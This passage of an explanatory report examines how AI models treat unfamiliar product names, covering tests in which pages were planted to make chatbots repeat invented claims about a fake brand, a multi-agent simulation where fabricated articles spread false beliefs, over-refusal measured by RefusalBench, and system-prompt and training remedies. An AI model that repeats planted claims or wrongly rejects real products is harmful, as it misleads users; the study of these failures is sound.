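Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode also repeated planted details. The two versions of ChatGPT did best and cited the official denials in 84% of their answers.

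Gemini at first replied that it could find no evidence of the brand, which might be fictional. After pages about the brand were planted, it gave a founder's name and a number of employees without expressing doubt. Gemini seems to have questioned the brand only while it found too few pages about it.

Claude never repeated an invented claim, but it also never used the official site. Makosiewicz suspects that it could not access the site's content, in which case its denials are not evidence of good judgement. If Xarumei had been a real company with a new website, the same answers would have been false rejections.

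The questions make the results hard to interpret. Search Engine Journal points out that 49 of the 56 were leading questions. These assumed something false, such as that a celebrity had endorsed the paperweights. A wrong answer could therefore mean that the model relied on a planted page or that it accepted the question's false premise, as models also do without search.

Perplexity confused Xarumei with Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker. PPC Land reports a critic's argument that this was reasonable, since the fictional brand had none of the usual signs of a real business. That would justify asking whether the user meant Xiaomi, but not inventing a claim that Xarumei made smartphones and insisting on it, as Perplexity did.

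Xarumei also shows a limit of the advice to trust a maker's own page. The earlier calculation used a likelihood ratio of 100 for official documentation, which assumed an established company such as Apple, whose reputation would suffer if it documented a phone that doesn't exist. The owner of a website built last week has no reputation to lose, so an unknown maker's site deserves little more weight than any other page by the product's promoters.

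### False claims in groups of agents

Tests with one invented name show that a fake can work, but not how often. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a simulation with 540 false claims. Each claim was about something that doesn't exist, such as a wristband called the Xiaomi Smart Band Rowan or a seventh member of the pop group IVE. The researchers also collected 1,618 real web pages on related subjects and checked that none mentioned the invented names.

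A typical trial had six agents running the same model. One of them, the fabricator, had instructions to promote the claim, while the other five had no assigned opinion. The fabricator first published an article in a small simulated web. Ten rounds followed, each with the same steps:

1. Each agent searched the simulated web for the claim and saw the top three results.
2. It read those results, messages from other agents and its own notes, and then accepted the claim, rejected it or declared itself uncertain.
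3. It sent a short message to the other agents and rewrote its notes.
4. The fabricator published another supporting article, and so did every agent that had accepted the claim.

An agent that believed the claim therefore produced new search results for the others.

After the last round, Yu and colleagues tested whether the false beliefs affected recommendations. For each of the 260 claims where a recommendation question made sense, they asked each of the five ordinary agents for three names, such as which three members of the pop group to follow. In one condition, the agents answered from what they had seen during the discussion. In the other, they also searched the simulated web again, using the recommendation question, and answered from both the new results and the earlier material. An answer counted as a failure if the three names included the non-existent person or thing.

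| Model | Accepted the claim when asked alone | Accepted it after ten rounds | Recommended the fake from earlier evidence | Recommended the fake after searching again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 47.2% | 15.3% | 13.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 34.0% | 15.6% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 52.3% | 35.5% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0% | 68.3% | 45.0% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 87.7% | 65.0% | 60.6% |
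| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 96.0% | 75.8% | 72.6% |

The acceptance figures cover all 540 claims, for agents that could all message one another. Qwen3-32B accepted none of the claims when asked alone and nearly all of them after the discussion, so a model's caution without search is a poor predictor of its caution with search. When an agent in the table recommended the fake product from earlier evidence, it put that product first in 77% to 92% of cases, compared with the one third expected by chance.

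Searching again lowered the rates by only about two to five percentage points. This result may not apply to second searches in general, because the agents kept their earlier evidence and searched the same simulated web, which by then contained many articles supporting the claim. A search of the maker's own product list might have helped much more, but the experiment didn't include one.

The rates may understate the problem for products. Across the Qwen models, agents accepted 98.1% of the false claims about commerce and 72.4% of those about mathematics. Yu and colleagues suggest that an invented product seems plausible because new products appear so routinely, whereas a model can reject a "largest prime number" because it has learned the proof that none exists. The Qwen models' acceptance rate fell only modestly, from 97.8% for the most plausible claims to 82.4% for the impossible ones.

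### How one article becomes several

Search was the main reason agents accepted false claims in the simulation. Qwen3-8B agents accepted 85.0% of the claims when they had only search, 27.5% when they had only messages from other agents, and 6.6% when they had only their own notes. In a separate test without discussion, the acceptance rate was 88.1% when one of the ten search results was a false article, and at least 98% when five or more were.

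Larger models sometimes asked for better evidence but then accepted articles that were not independent. In a trial with GPT-5.5, one agent was uncertain about the Xiaomi Smart Band Rowan in the first round because only one source mentioned it. In the second round, it found three articles about the band and accepted that it existed. The fabricator had written one of them, and agents that already believed the claim had written the other two. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent made the same mistake about an invented Amazon research division, calling two such articles "independent sources". Both agents were right to wait for confirmation, but neither checked where the new articles had got their information.

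Rewriting can make it harder to tell whether two articles are independent. A Gemini 2.5 Flash agent accepted an invented OpenAI model called Nano Guava based on one article. It then wrote its own article, adding a detail from a real page about running AI on phones and laptops, so that it looked like a separate account of the release. New details are therefore a weaker sign of independence when a language model may have written the page.

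The quality of the fake also seems to matter. Claude Opus 5 accepted 47.2% of the claims fabricated by another copy of Opus 5, but only 10% of those fabricated by the much smaller Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 52.3% to 30.6% in the same comparison, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 64.7% to 81.2%. The figures for Qwen3-8B's fabrications come from a sample of 100 claims. Still, the results for the strongest models suggest that their resistance could weaken as fakes become better written.

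The simulation was in some respects harder on agents than the ordinary web. Agents searched for the full wording of the claim in a collection with about seven background pages per claim, so the false articles had little competition. On the ordinary web, a false article about a famous subject would compete with many more pages. But the simulation is fairly realistic for a name that only its promoters use.

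The simulation may also have been easier because some claims, including the one about the Rowan, gave dates before the models' training cutoffs. Failing to remember such a product was stronger evidence that it did not exist than failing to remember one that supposedly came out last month.

### Correction after a fake has spread

When Yu and colleagues stopped the fabricator halfway through, acceptance among Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B agents changed by less than one percentage point over the remaining rounds. The articles were still searchable, and the agents kept their notes.

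The researchers then tried four remedies with Qwen3-8B. Two applied from the start, and two began after the fabricator had stopped.

| Remedy | Claims accepted at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Reminder to judge independently and assess information from other sources | 79.7% |
| "Official source" label on the real background pages | 83.4% |
| One article refuting the claim | 57.1% |
| Notice to every agent that the claim is false | 27.8% |

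The label probably failed because the real pages didn't mention the invented product, so an agent could trust those pages completely and still believe the Rowan existed. The two specific corrections worked better because they addressed the claim directly, but agents still accepted the claim in more than a quarter of their final answers after an explicit notice.

The notice also carries a risk that this experiment did not test, because every claim was false and the notice was therefore always right. An agent that obeys such notices would presumably reject a real product if someone issued a notice by mistake or a competitor faked one.

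### Measuring errors in both directions

An agent that rejected everything would have scored perfectly on Yu and colleagues' test. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error on the same models, but with questions about supplied text rather than products. They started with questions that models could answer from a passage and used language models to introduce a flaw into the question or the passage. The six kinds of flaw included missing information, contradictions and false premises, such as a question about a company's non-existent "Mars division".

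Each flaw was slight, clear or severe. A model was supposed to answer despite a slight flaw, but refuse and give the right reason when the flaw was clear or severe. One set had 1,600 questions, each with a single passage. Another had 1,506 questions with several documents, which is closer to reading search results.

No model did well on both sets. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy on single passages, at 73.0%, but scored only 36.1% with several documents. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with several documents, at 47.4%. A refusal for the wrong reason counts as a failure, so these scores understate how often the models noticed that something was wrong.

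On the single passages, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused over 60% of those it should have answered. The first figure alone would make it look excellent at rejecting false premises. The answerable questions contained slight flaws, so GPT-4o would probably refuse a smaller share of ordinary questions.

The results combine all six kinds of flaw, so a model's score on false premises alone could be quite different. The models tested are also old. But Muhamed and colleagues found that neither larger models nor longer reasoning improved refusal, which is some reason to doubt that the problem will disappear on its own as models become more capable. They think training can improve refusal.

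### Trading one error for the other

As GPT-4o's result illustrates, any rule that makes a model less likely to accept new products as real will keep it from accepting some fake products, but also some real ones.

The illustrative numbers from the earlier calculation show how large the trade-off can be. Suppose 72 of 100 unfamiliar product names belong to real products and 28 are fake. A search finds a supporting page for 50% of the real products and 10% of the fakes, and two independent pages for 25% of the real products and 1% of the fakes. The last column assumes instead that somebody has planted several pages for half of the fakes.

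| Rule for accepting a product | Real products not accepted | Fakes accepted | Fakes accepted, with planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never accept an unfamiliar name | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Require two pages that look independent | 54 | fewer than 1 | at least 14 |
| Require one page | 36 | about 3 | at least 14 |
| Accept every name | 0 | 28 | 28 |

Requiring a second page before the model accepts a product prevents two or three false acceptances when no one has planted pages, but the model then doesn't accept 18 more real products. If someone has planted pages, the stricter rule excludes just as many real products and prevents almost no false acceptances, because anyone who can plant one page can plant a second.

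How strict a model should be depends on the harm that each error does. Let *p* be the probability that the product exists, *A* the harm from accepting a fake, and *R* the harm from rejecting a real product. Accepting the product does less expected harm than rejecting it when

p > A / (A + R)

If accepting a fake product is as bad as rejecting a real one, the model should accept a product that is more likely than not to exist. If accepting a fake is nine times as bad, the model should require a probability above 90%. Someone who asks how to pair the headphones in their hand risks little if the model accepts the name they give. Someone who wants to buy a wristband to monitor their diabetes could be seriously harmed if the model accepts a fake, so the same evidence might justify accepting the headphones but not recommending the wristband.

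A developer can't simply set this threshold on the model's stated confidence. In RefusalBench, models gave their highest confidence for more than 73% of their responses, while their accuracy was between 40% and 69%. Raising the required confidence would have had little effect on those responses.

The model can also report what it found without deciding whether the product exists. If a search for the Apollo-9 finds only promotional articles, the model can say that it found no shop with the wristband in stock and no test by an established reviewer, so it can't recommend the product. This answer would be fair even if the wristband turned out to be real.

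Better evidence can reduce both errors, whereas making the rule stricter or looser reduces one but increases the other. The results for the two versions of ChatGPT in the Xarumei test suggest this may be possible, since both used the brand's website and still rejected most of the planted claims. However, none of the product tests above included a real new product, so they don't show how many real ones the more sceptical systems would have rejected. Measuring that would require a test that supplies the same number and kinds of pages about real new products as about invented ones.

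## Instructions and training meant to correct the behaviour

A developer who wants a model to respond better to new products can give it instructions or change its training. Instructions are quick to write and easy to replace, and Anthropic publishes some of the instructions it gives Claude. But separate tests are needed to find out whether a model follows them. Researchers can measure the effects of training more directly, though the most relevant study used very small models.

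### Claude's instructions about its cutoff

Anthropic addresses the knowledge cutoff in one paragraph near the end of its 9 November 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 5. It gives the end of May 2026 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge and asks Claude to answer as "a highly informed individual in May 2026" would when talking to someone from today. The published text has a placeholder for today's date, which Anthropic's software presumably fills in for each conversation.

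In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes that the same date placeholder appears near the end of the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, and thinks this position makes sense for caching. A server can store its work on the start of a prompt and reuse it as long as that text stays the same. If the date were at the top, the server would have to process everything after it again whenever the date changed.

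The paragraph then gives rules for several kinds of question:

- For current news and officeholders, Claude gives its latest information, warns that it may be outdated and recommends a web search.
- When Claude isn't certain that it remembers something correctly, it says so and suggests turning on search.
- Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims about events after May 2026 that it can't verify.
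- Claude mentions its cutoff only when it is relevant.

A question about the newest iPhone resembles the first kind, so Claude would name the iPhone 17 series and add that Apple has probably released newer phones since. A question that names the iPhone 18 Pro comes under the third rule, because it assumes something Claude can't verify.

The comparison with an informed person may help more than the two dates alone. Ahmed and colleagues found that models rarely inferred from two dates that a document was outdated. Someone who had heard no news since May would still know that Apple releases phones every autumn, so an iPhone 18 Pro in November wouldn't surprise them. There seems to be no published test of whether a model draws that conclusion from the comparison.

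The prompt has a stricter rule for over-the-counter children's medicine. Claude must not give a dose from memory. It must either find the product's label through search and confirm it against an official copy, or refer the person to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor. This rule applies however confident the model is, which is sensible because a model can be very confident in an outdated answer. The same rule would be excessive for headphones, where a wrong answer does little harm.

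### Notices about single facts

A prompt can also supply a fact that the model is missing, as does the notice about the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The notice includes a statement that Claude has no other knowledge of these events, along with instructions not to deny them, to check for later developments if it can search, and otherwise to suggest Anthropic's site.

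Without the notice, the general rule would require Claude to neither confirm nor deny something its developer had announced publicly, which users could easily see as evasive.

In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) reports that the prompt for Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current US president and was inaugurated on 20 January 2025. He explains that without this line, the model would deny that Trump was president, because of its knowledge cutoff and because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic removed the line for Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. Willison attributes the removal to the new model's reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2026, a year after the inauguration.

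Willison doesn't describe testing either model without the line, but his explanation is plausible. If he is right, the model had learned that a similar claim was false and so rejected the true one, which is a different fault from missing a fact. The same could happen with products when false reports of a launch come before the real one. A model trained on text up to July 2026 might learn that reports of a GPT-6 launch in May were wrong, and then dismiss the real launch in September.

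The removal of an instruction is weak evidence that the model no longer needs it. In the Opus 4.7 prompt, Anthropic also dropped a line that told Claude to avoid words such as "genuinely" and "honestly". Willison assumed that the new model no longer overused them, but the line reappeared in the prompts for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

Notices work for a few facts that many people ask about, but no prompt could list every new phone and speech model. Notices also go out of date. On 30 October the Opus 5 prompt gave Fable 5.1 as the current Fable model, and by 9 November it gave Fable 5.2. If Anthropic released the new model even a day before it updated the prompt, a Claude that treated the old list as complete could have told people that Fable 5.2 didn't exist. The prompt reduces this risk by adding that details may have changed. But the November version still describes the redirection of queries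 from Fable to Opus 5 as "very recent", although Fable 5, which launched with this kind of safeguard, was five months old by then.

A model that accepts notices about new products also needs some protection against fake ones. Anthropic tells Claude to be cautious with text in a user's message that claims to come from Anthropic, since the user could have added it. If a user pastes in a notice announcing a "Claude 7", Claude should handle it like any other claim it can't verify.

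### A user who is holding the product

Suppose someone writes to Claude Opus 5 in November 2026, with search off, "I've just unboxed my iPhone 18 Pro. How do I pair my headphones?" Apple released the phone after May 2026, so Claude can't verify that it exists. If Claude applied its rule literally, it would tell the user that it could neither confirm nor deny the phone's existence, which would be true but wouldn't help them pair their headphones.

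The user's statement is also good evidence. In the earlier formula, a person who says they have just unboxed a phone might lower the starting probability that it doesn't exist to 0.01, with 0.3 for a release before the cutoff and 0.69 for one after it. With a 95% chance that the model would remember an older phone, the odds that this one exists are:

(0.05 × 0.3 + 0.69) / 0.01 = 70.5

The probability that the phone is real is 98.6%, so withholding acceptance would make sense only if accepting a fake phone did over 70 times as much harm as rejecting a real one. The difference in harm is clearly not that large when the question is about headphones.

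The best defence of the rule is that it limits what Claude asserts and leaves it free to help. Claude can take the user's word for the phone without vouching for it:

> I don't have information about the iPhone 18 Pro, but on earlier iPhones you put the headphones in pairing mode, open Settings, then Bluetooth, and tap their name. It probably works the same way on yours.

An informed person from May 2026 would answer in much the same way, so this reply also fits the first sentence of Anthropic's paragraph. It would be reasonable even if the user's phone were counterfeit, because it makes no claim about what they bought.

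The rule also has to cover claims far more serious than those about phones. People tell chatbots that a president has been captured, that a bank has collapsed or that a medicine is no longer on sale, and some of these claims are false. A rule to accept whatever is probable would require Claude to estimate the probability, which models often do badly, particularly when they have the date wrong. The rule to "neither confirm nor deny" avoids that estimate and would have prevented ChatGPT's "That didn't happen" about Nicolás Maduro, although it makes some replies about phones awkward.

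This defence is convincing only if Claude reads the rule as one about assertions. Anthropic could make that clearer by adding a sentence that tells Claude to take people's word about things they own when a mistake would do little harm. The sentence would need that condition because owning an "Apollo-9" wristband shows that an object with that name exists, but not that it can measure blood sugar.

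### What Anthropic doesn't publish

These rules come from only one version of the prompt. Anthropic explains on its *System prompts* page that, for current models, it publishes the version it uses in some chats with web search off. It uses other versions when search is on and doesn't publish them. Its prompt updates also don't apply to the Claude API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. Those companies have to supply the date and any rules about the cutoff themselves.

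Search is the main remedy when a product is missing from the training data, so the unpublished versions of Claude's prompt matter more here, as they presumably cover when Claude should search and which pages it should trust. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool that its published prompt didn't mention, the model replied that its core prompt was followed by further blocks for whichever features were on, including "web search and citation guidelines". This agrees with Anthropic's account, but a model can misreport its instructions, and the reply didn't include the wording of the search rules. The complete prompts that people extract from chatbots and post online are also uncertain evidence unless the developer confirms them.

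One public rule about tools in the Opus 4.7 prompt, as Willison quotes it, is that Claude should use a tool such as search before asking the person, if the tool could resolve an ambiguity or supply missing information. If someone with search on asked about the "iPhone Duo", this rule would favour looking it up over asking whether the name was a typo.

Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. Google and OpenAI publish guidance in other forms.

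### Google's advice to developers

Google suggests sentences that developers can add to Gemini 3 Flash's system prompt. One is an instruction to follow the provided date when writing search queries for time-sensitive questions, and it ends with "Remember it is 2026 this year." Another gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025. Google also recommends turning on its search tool when the model may need recent or little-known facts.

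Google probably suggests the reminder because the model sometimes gets the year wrong. But if a developer copies the reminder into a program and doesn't update it, the model will still give the year as 2026 throughout 2027. It is safer for the program to insert the date automatically, as Anthropic's placeholder allows.

The suggested sentence also covers only the search query and includes no instruction to take recent results seriously. Even with the right date in its prompt, Gemini 3.0 Pro could find the right pages and still describe them as fictional. The sentence might also lead the model to add "2026" to queries that work better without a year.

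Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may revert to its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by stating that crabs are fictional. A current page about the newest iPhone also contradicts that data. The model can't determine from the contradiction alone whether the page is fictional or its own information is old.

Google suggests telling the model that the supplied text is the only source of truth. Its sample wording instructs the model to treat any fact that the text doesn't mention as "completely untruthful", and to say that the information is not available if the text doesn't contain the answer. For new products, these two instructions can lead to different replies. If a shop gives the model its stock list and a customer asks about an iPhone 18 Pro that isn't on it, the first instruction suggests wrongly telling the customer that there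 is no such phone, while the second suggests the correct reply, that the list doesn't include it.

The same wording would make it harder for a model to reject claims from an unreliable web page. A model that had only PixelMind AI's article would have to report that GPT-6 has a context window of 2 million tokens. The instruction is therefore much better suited to a shop that has checked its own product list than to an assistant that reads the open web.

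According to the guide, broad instructions such as "do not infer" or "do not guess" can make Gemini 3 fail at basic logic and arithmetic, or stop it from combining information from different parts of a document. Google suggests instead telling the model to first check that it has the information or ability it needs, and to reply "No Info" and stop if it doesn't. Without search, a model could check only its memory, so it would reply "No Info" to almost every question about a new phone, which is better than inventing a screen size but doesn't help the person who asked.

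### Uncertainty in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a general description of how its models should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The October 2025 edition lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors, along with avoiding the errors and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves (OpenAI, 2025).

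The Spec gives its instructions different levels of authority. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists "Express uncertainty" in the February 2025 edition as a guideline and the instruction to avoid factual errors as a user-level default. Under that edition, users have to override a user-level default explicitly, but context can override a guideline (OpenAI, 2025). For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed it to swear.

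By this logic, a user who asks for the newest iPhone "in three words, no waffle" may have waived the warning that the answer could be outdated. They haven't waived accuracy, which a model without search can't guarantee. The warning is the only protection the model can offer, so a good reply would include it even if that takes more than three words.

### From instructions to behaviour

A system prompt records what the developer asked for, which may differ from what the model does. Willison tested a sample exchange from the Fable 5.1 prompt, in which someone asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent the same request, Claude gave almost the same reply and drew the axolotl.

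This single trial suggests that a model can follow a worked example very closely when the request matches it. Anthropic's paragraph about the cutoff has no such example, so the model has to infer how the rule applies to a phone, a rumour or a new president.

Tests of more general instructions had mixed results. Pęzik and colleagues told every model to admit when it didn't know an answer, but only some did so reliably. Walters and colleagues put the current date in every prompt and still got some outdated answers. Neither team tested Anthropic's wording, so these results show only that developers can't assume a model will comply.

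Developers and researchers test whether models follow published rules. OpenAI says early results on how well its models follow the Model Spec show progress and room for improvement. *SpecEval* (2025) tests models against their developers' published specifications, and also tries specifications and AI judges from other companies. A fairly simple way to test the cutoff paragraph would be to ask a model about the same real and invented products with and without the paragraph, and count the false rejections, false acceptances and unhelpful replies.

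### Training on text without names

Training can change a model's behaviour even where the developer has no control over the prompt. One approach is to make the model rely less on its memory, so that it has fewer old answers that conflict with a new page. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowledgeless Language Models* by removing most names from the training text.

Their software finds the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in each document and replaces each one with a placeholder such as PERSON184. A name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document but gets an unrelated one in other documents. The model can therefore learn how a biography or a company report works, but can't easily learn facts about a particular person or company. Numbers and dates stay in the text. When someone asks the finished model a question, the software replaces the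 names in the question and any supplied documents, then restores the real names in the answer.

The researchers trained pairs of models with the same design, one on the original text and the other on the text without names. They then trained each model on examples from every test it would take. The table shows results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens.

| Measure | Original text | Text without names |
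|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, no documents supplied | 27.3% right | 2.1% right |
| Natural Questions, score with search results | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA, score with search results | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| FEVER (checking claims), score with search results | 79.6 | 84.2 |
| Natural Questions, how often the model chose to search | 41% | 56% |
| Natural Questions, unsupported answers with the search tool | 21.5% | 13.2% |

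The model trained without names lost almost all its memory for facts, but made better use of search results. It also declined to answer more often, for instance on 19% of Natural Questions instead of 11%. Cohen and colleagues report relative gains of 20% to 25% with search results, which fits the first two question sets, but the gain on FEVER was only about 6%. Averaged over their tests, the gain was 8.4 points when the right passage was missing from the results and 3.3 points when it was there.

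The improvement doesn't seem to come from training on damaged text in general. When the researchers hid random words or shuffled the names instead, the models improved only slightly.

A model that receives placeholders instead of names could hardly reject a product because its name was new. It would have to judge the iPhone 15 Pro, the iPhone 18 Pro and the Apollo-9 each by the surrounding text. But it would also lose some protection against fakes. The software that inserts the placeholders would replace "Apple" too, so the model couldn't use the publisher's name to tell Apple's own page from a content farm's. Another part of the system would have to track which sources deserve trust. Cohen and colleagues supplied passages from Wikipedia, so their search tests don't show how such a model would handle planted pages.

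The software also misses an estimated 10% to 13% of names, and the researchers suspect it misses rare ones more often. The name of a product announced last week would be rare, so it may reach the model unchanged.

The largest models in the study had 3 billion parameters, and none trained on more than 20 billion tokens, which is tiny by commercial standards. A commercial assistant without memorized knowledge would also have to look up basic facts, such as who made the first iPhone. The study is useful mainly as evidence that training affects how much weight a model gives to supplied text, and that a model can learn to give it more weight while losing most of its memorized knowledge.

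### Training a model to say that it doesn't know

Cohen and colleagues also tested a method that works on ordinary models. They trained a model on half of the training questions, tested it on the other half, replaced each wrong answer with "I don't know the answer", and trained it again on the changed set. Meta's refusal training for Llama 3 was similar.

For comparison, the researchers took models without this extra training and discarded any answer whose probability fell below a threshold. For each model, they chose the threshold that best balanced precision (the share of attempted answers that were right) and recall. If recall means the share of all questions answered correctly, as the other figures suggest, the averages for five model sizes are roughly as follows.

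| Per 100 questions, with text supplied | Right, with threshold | Wrong, with threshold | Right, after extra training | Wrong, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained on the original text | 25 | 34 | 20 | 18 |
| Models trained without names | 28 | 19 | 23 | 8 |

For the ordinary models, the extra training removed about 16 wrong answers per hundred questions, but also 5 right ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on the scoring. The score falls from 25 to 20 if wrong answers aren't penalised, but rises from −9 to 2 if each one loses a point. A developer who doesn't penalise wrong answers would therefore have a reason to leave out the extra training, which is the problem Kalai and colleagues describe.

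The comparison doesn't show that the extra training is better than a threshold, because a stricter threshold would also have removed wrong answers along with some right ones. Part of the training's appeal is that the finished model declines to answer by itself, without a program that checks probabilities.

When developers train a model to handle questions about unfamiliar products, the wording of the reply they teach it matters as much as how often the model gives that reply. "I don't know the answer" is a fair reply about an iPhone released after the training cutoff. If a developer asked about invented products during training and rewarded the reply "that product doesn't exist", the model would probably say the same about real new phones, because it can't distinguish them from invented ones from memory alone.

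### Telling a model what to expect

A third kind of training would teach the model about its own situation. In the discussion of Gemini 3.0 Pro's habit of treating the present as hypothetical, a LessWrong commenter proposed a training document about what it is like to be an AI model. It would explain that the model's knowledge will at some point be months out of date, and that search results will then surprise it as much as they would someone who had spent those months without news. The commenter also suggested preparing several versions for different periods as LoRAs, small sets of extra weights added to a finished model, and switching to a new one each month.

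The document addresses the most likely cause of false rejection, a model's assumption that little time has passed. It uses training to teach essentially the same thing as the "highly informed individual" sentence in Anthropic's prompt. Unlike a prompt, training would also help people who use the model through an API or run it on their own computers, where there may be no instruction about the date.

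The monthly versions look less useful, because a program can easily put the date in a prompt and someone running an open model may never install an update. The verb tenses of the small OLMo 2 model also suggest that training a model to state a date may change little else. A model with a monthly add-on could similarly answer "November 2026" correctly and still call the iPhone 18 Pro a rumour.

Nobody seems to have published a test of the proposal. The most likely side effect is that a model trained to expect surprises would also accept more false claims, such as a wristband's "black hole-level battery life". A developer could counter this by training the model on both search results about real products from after the cutoff, which it should accept, and planted pages about invented products, which it should question.
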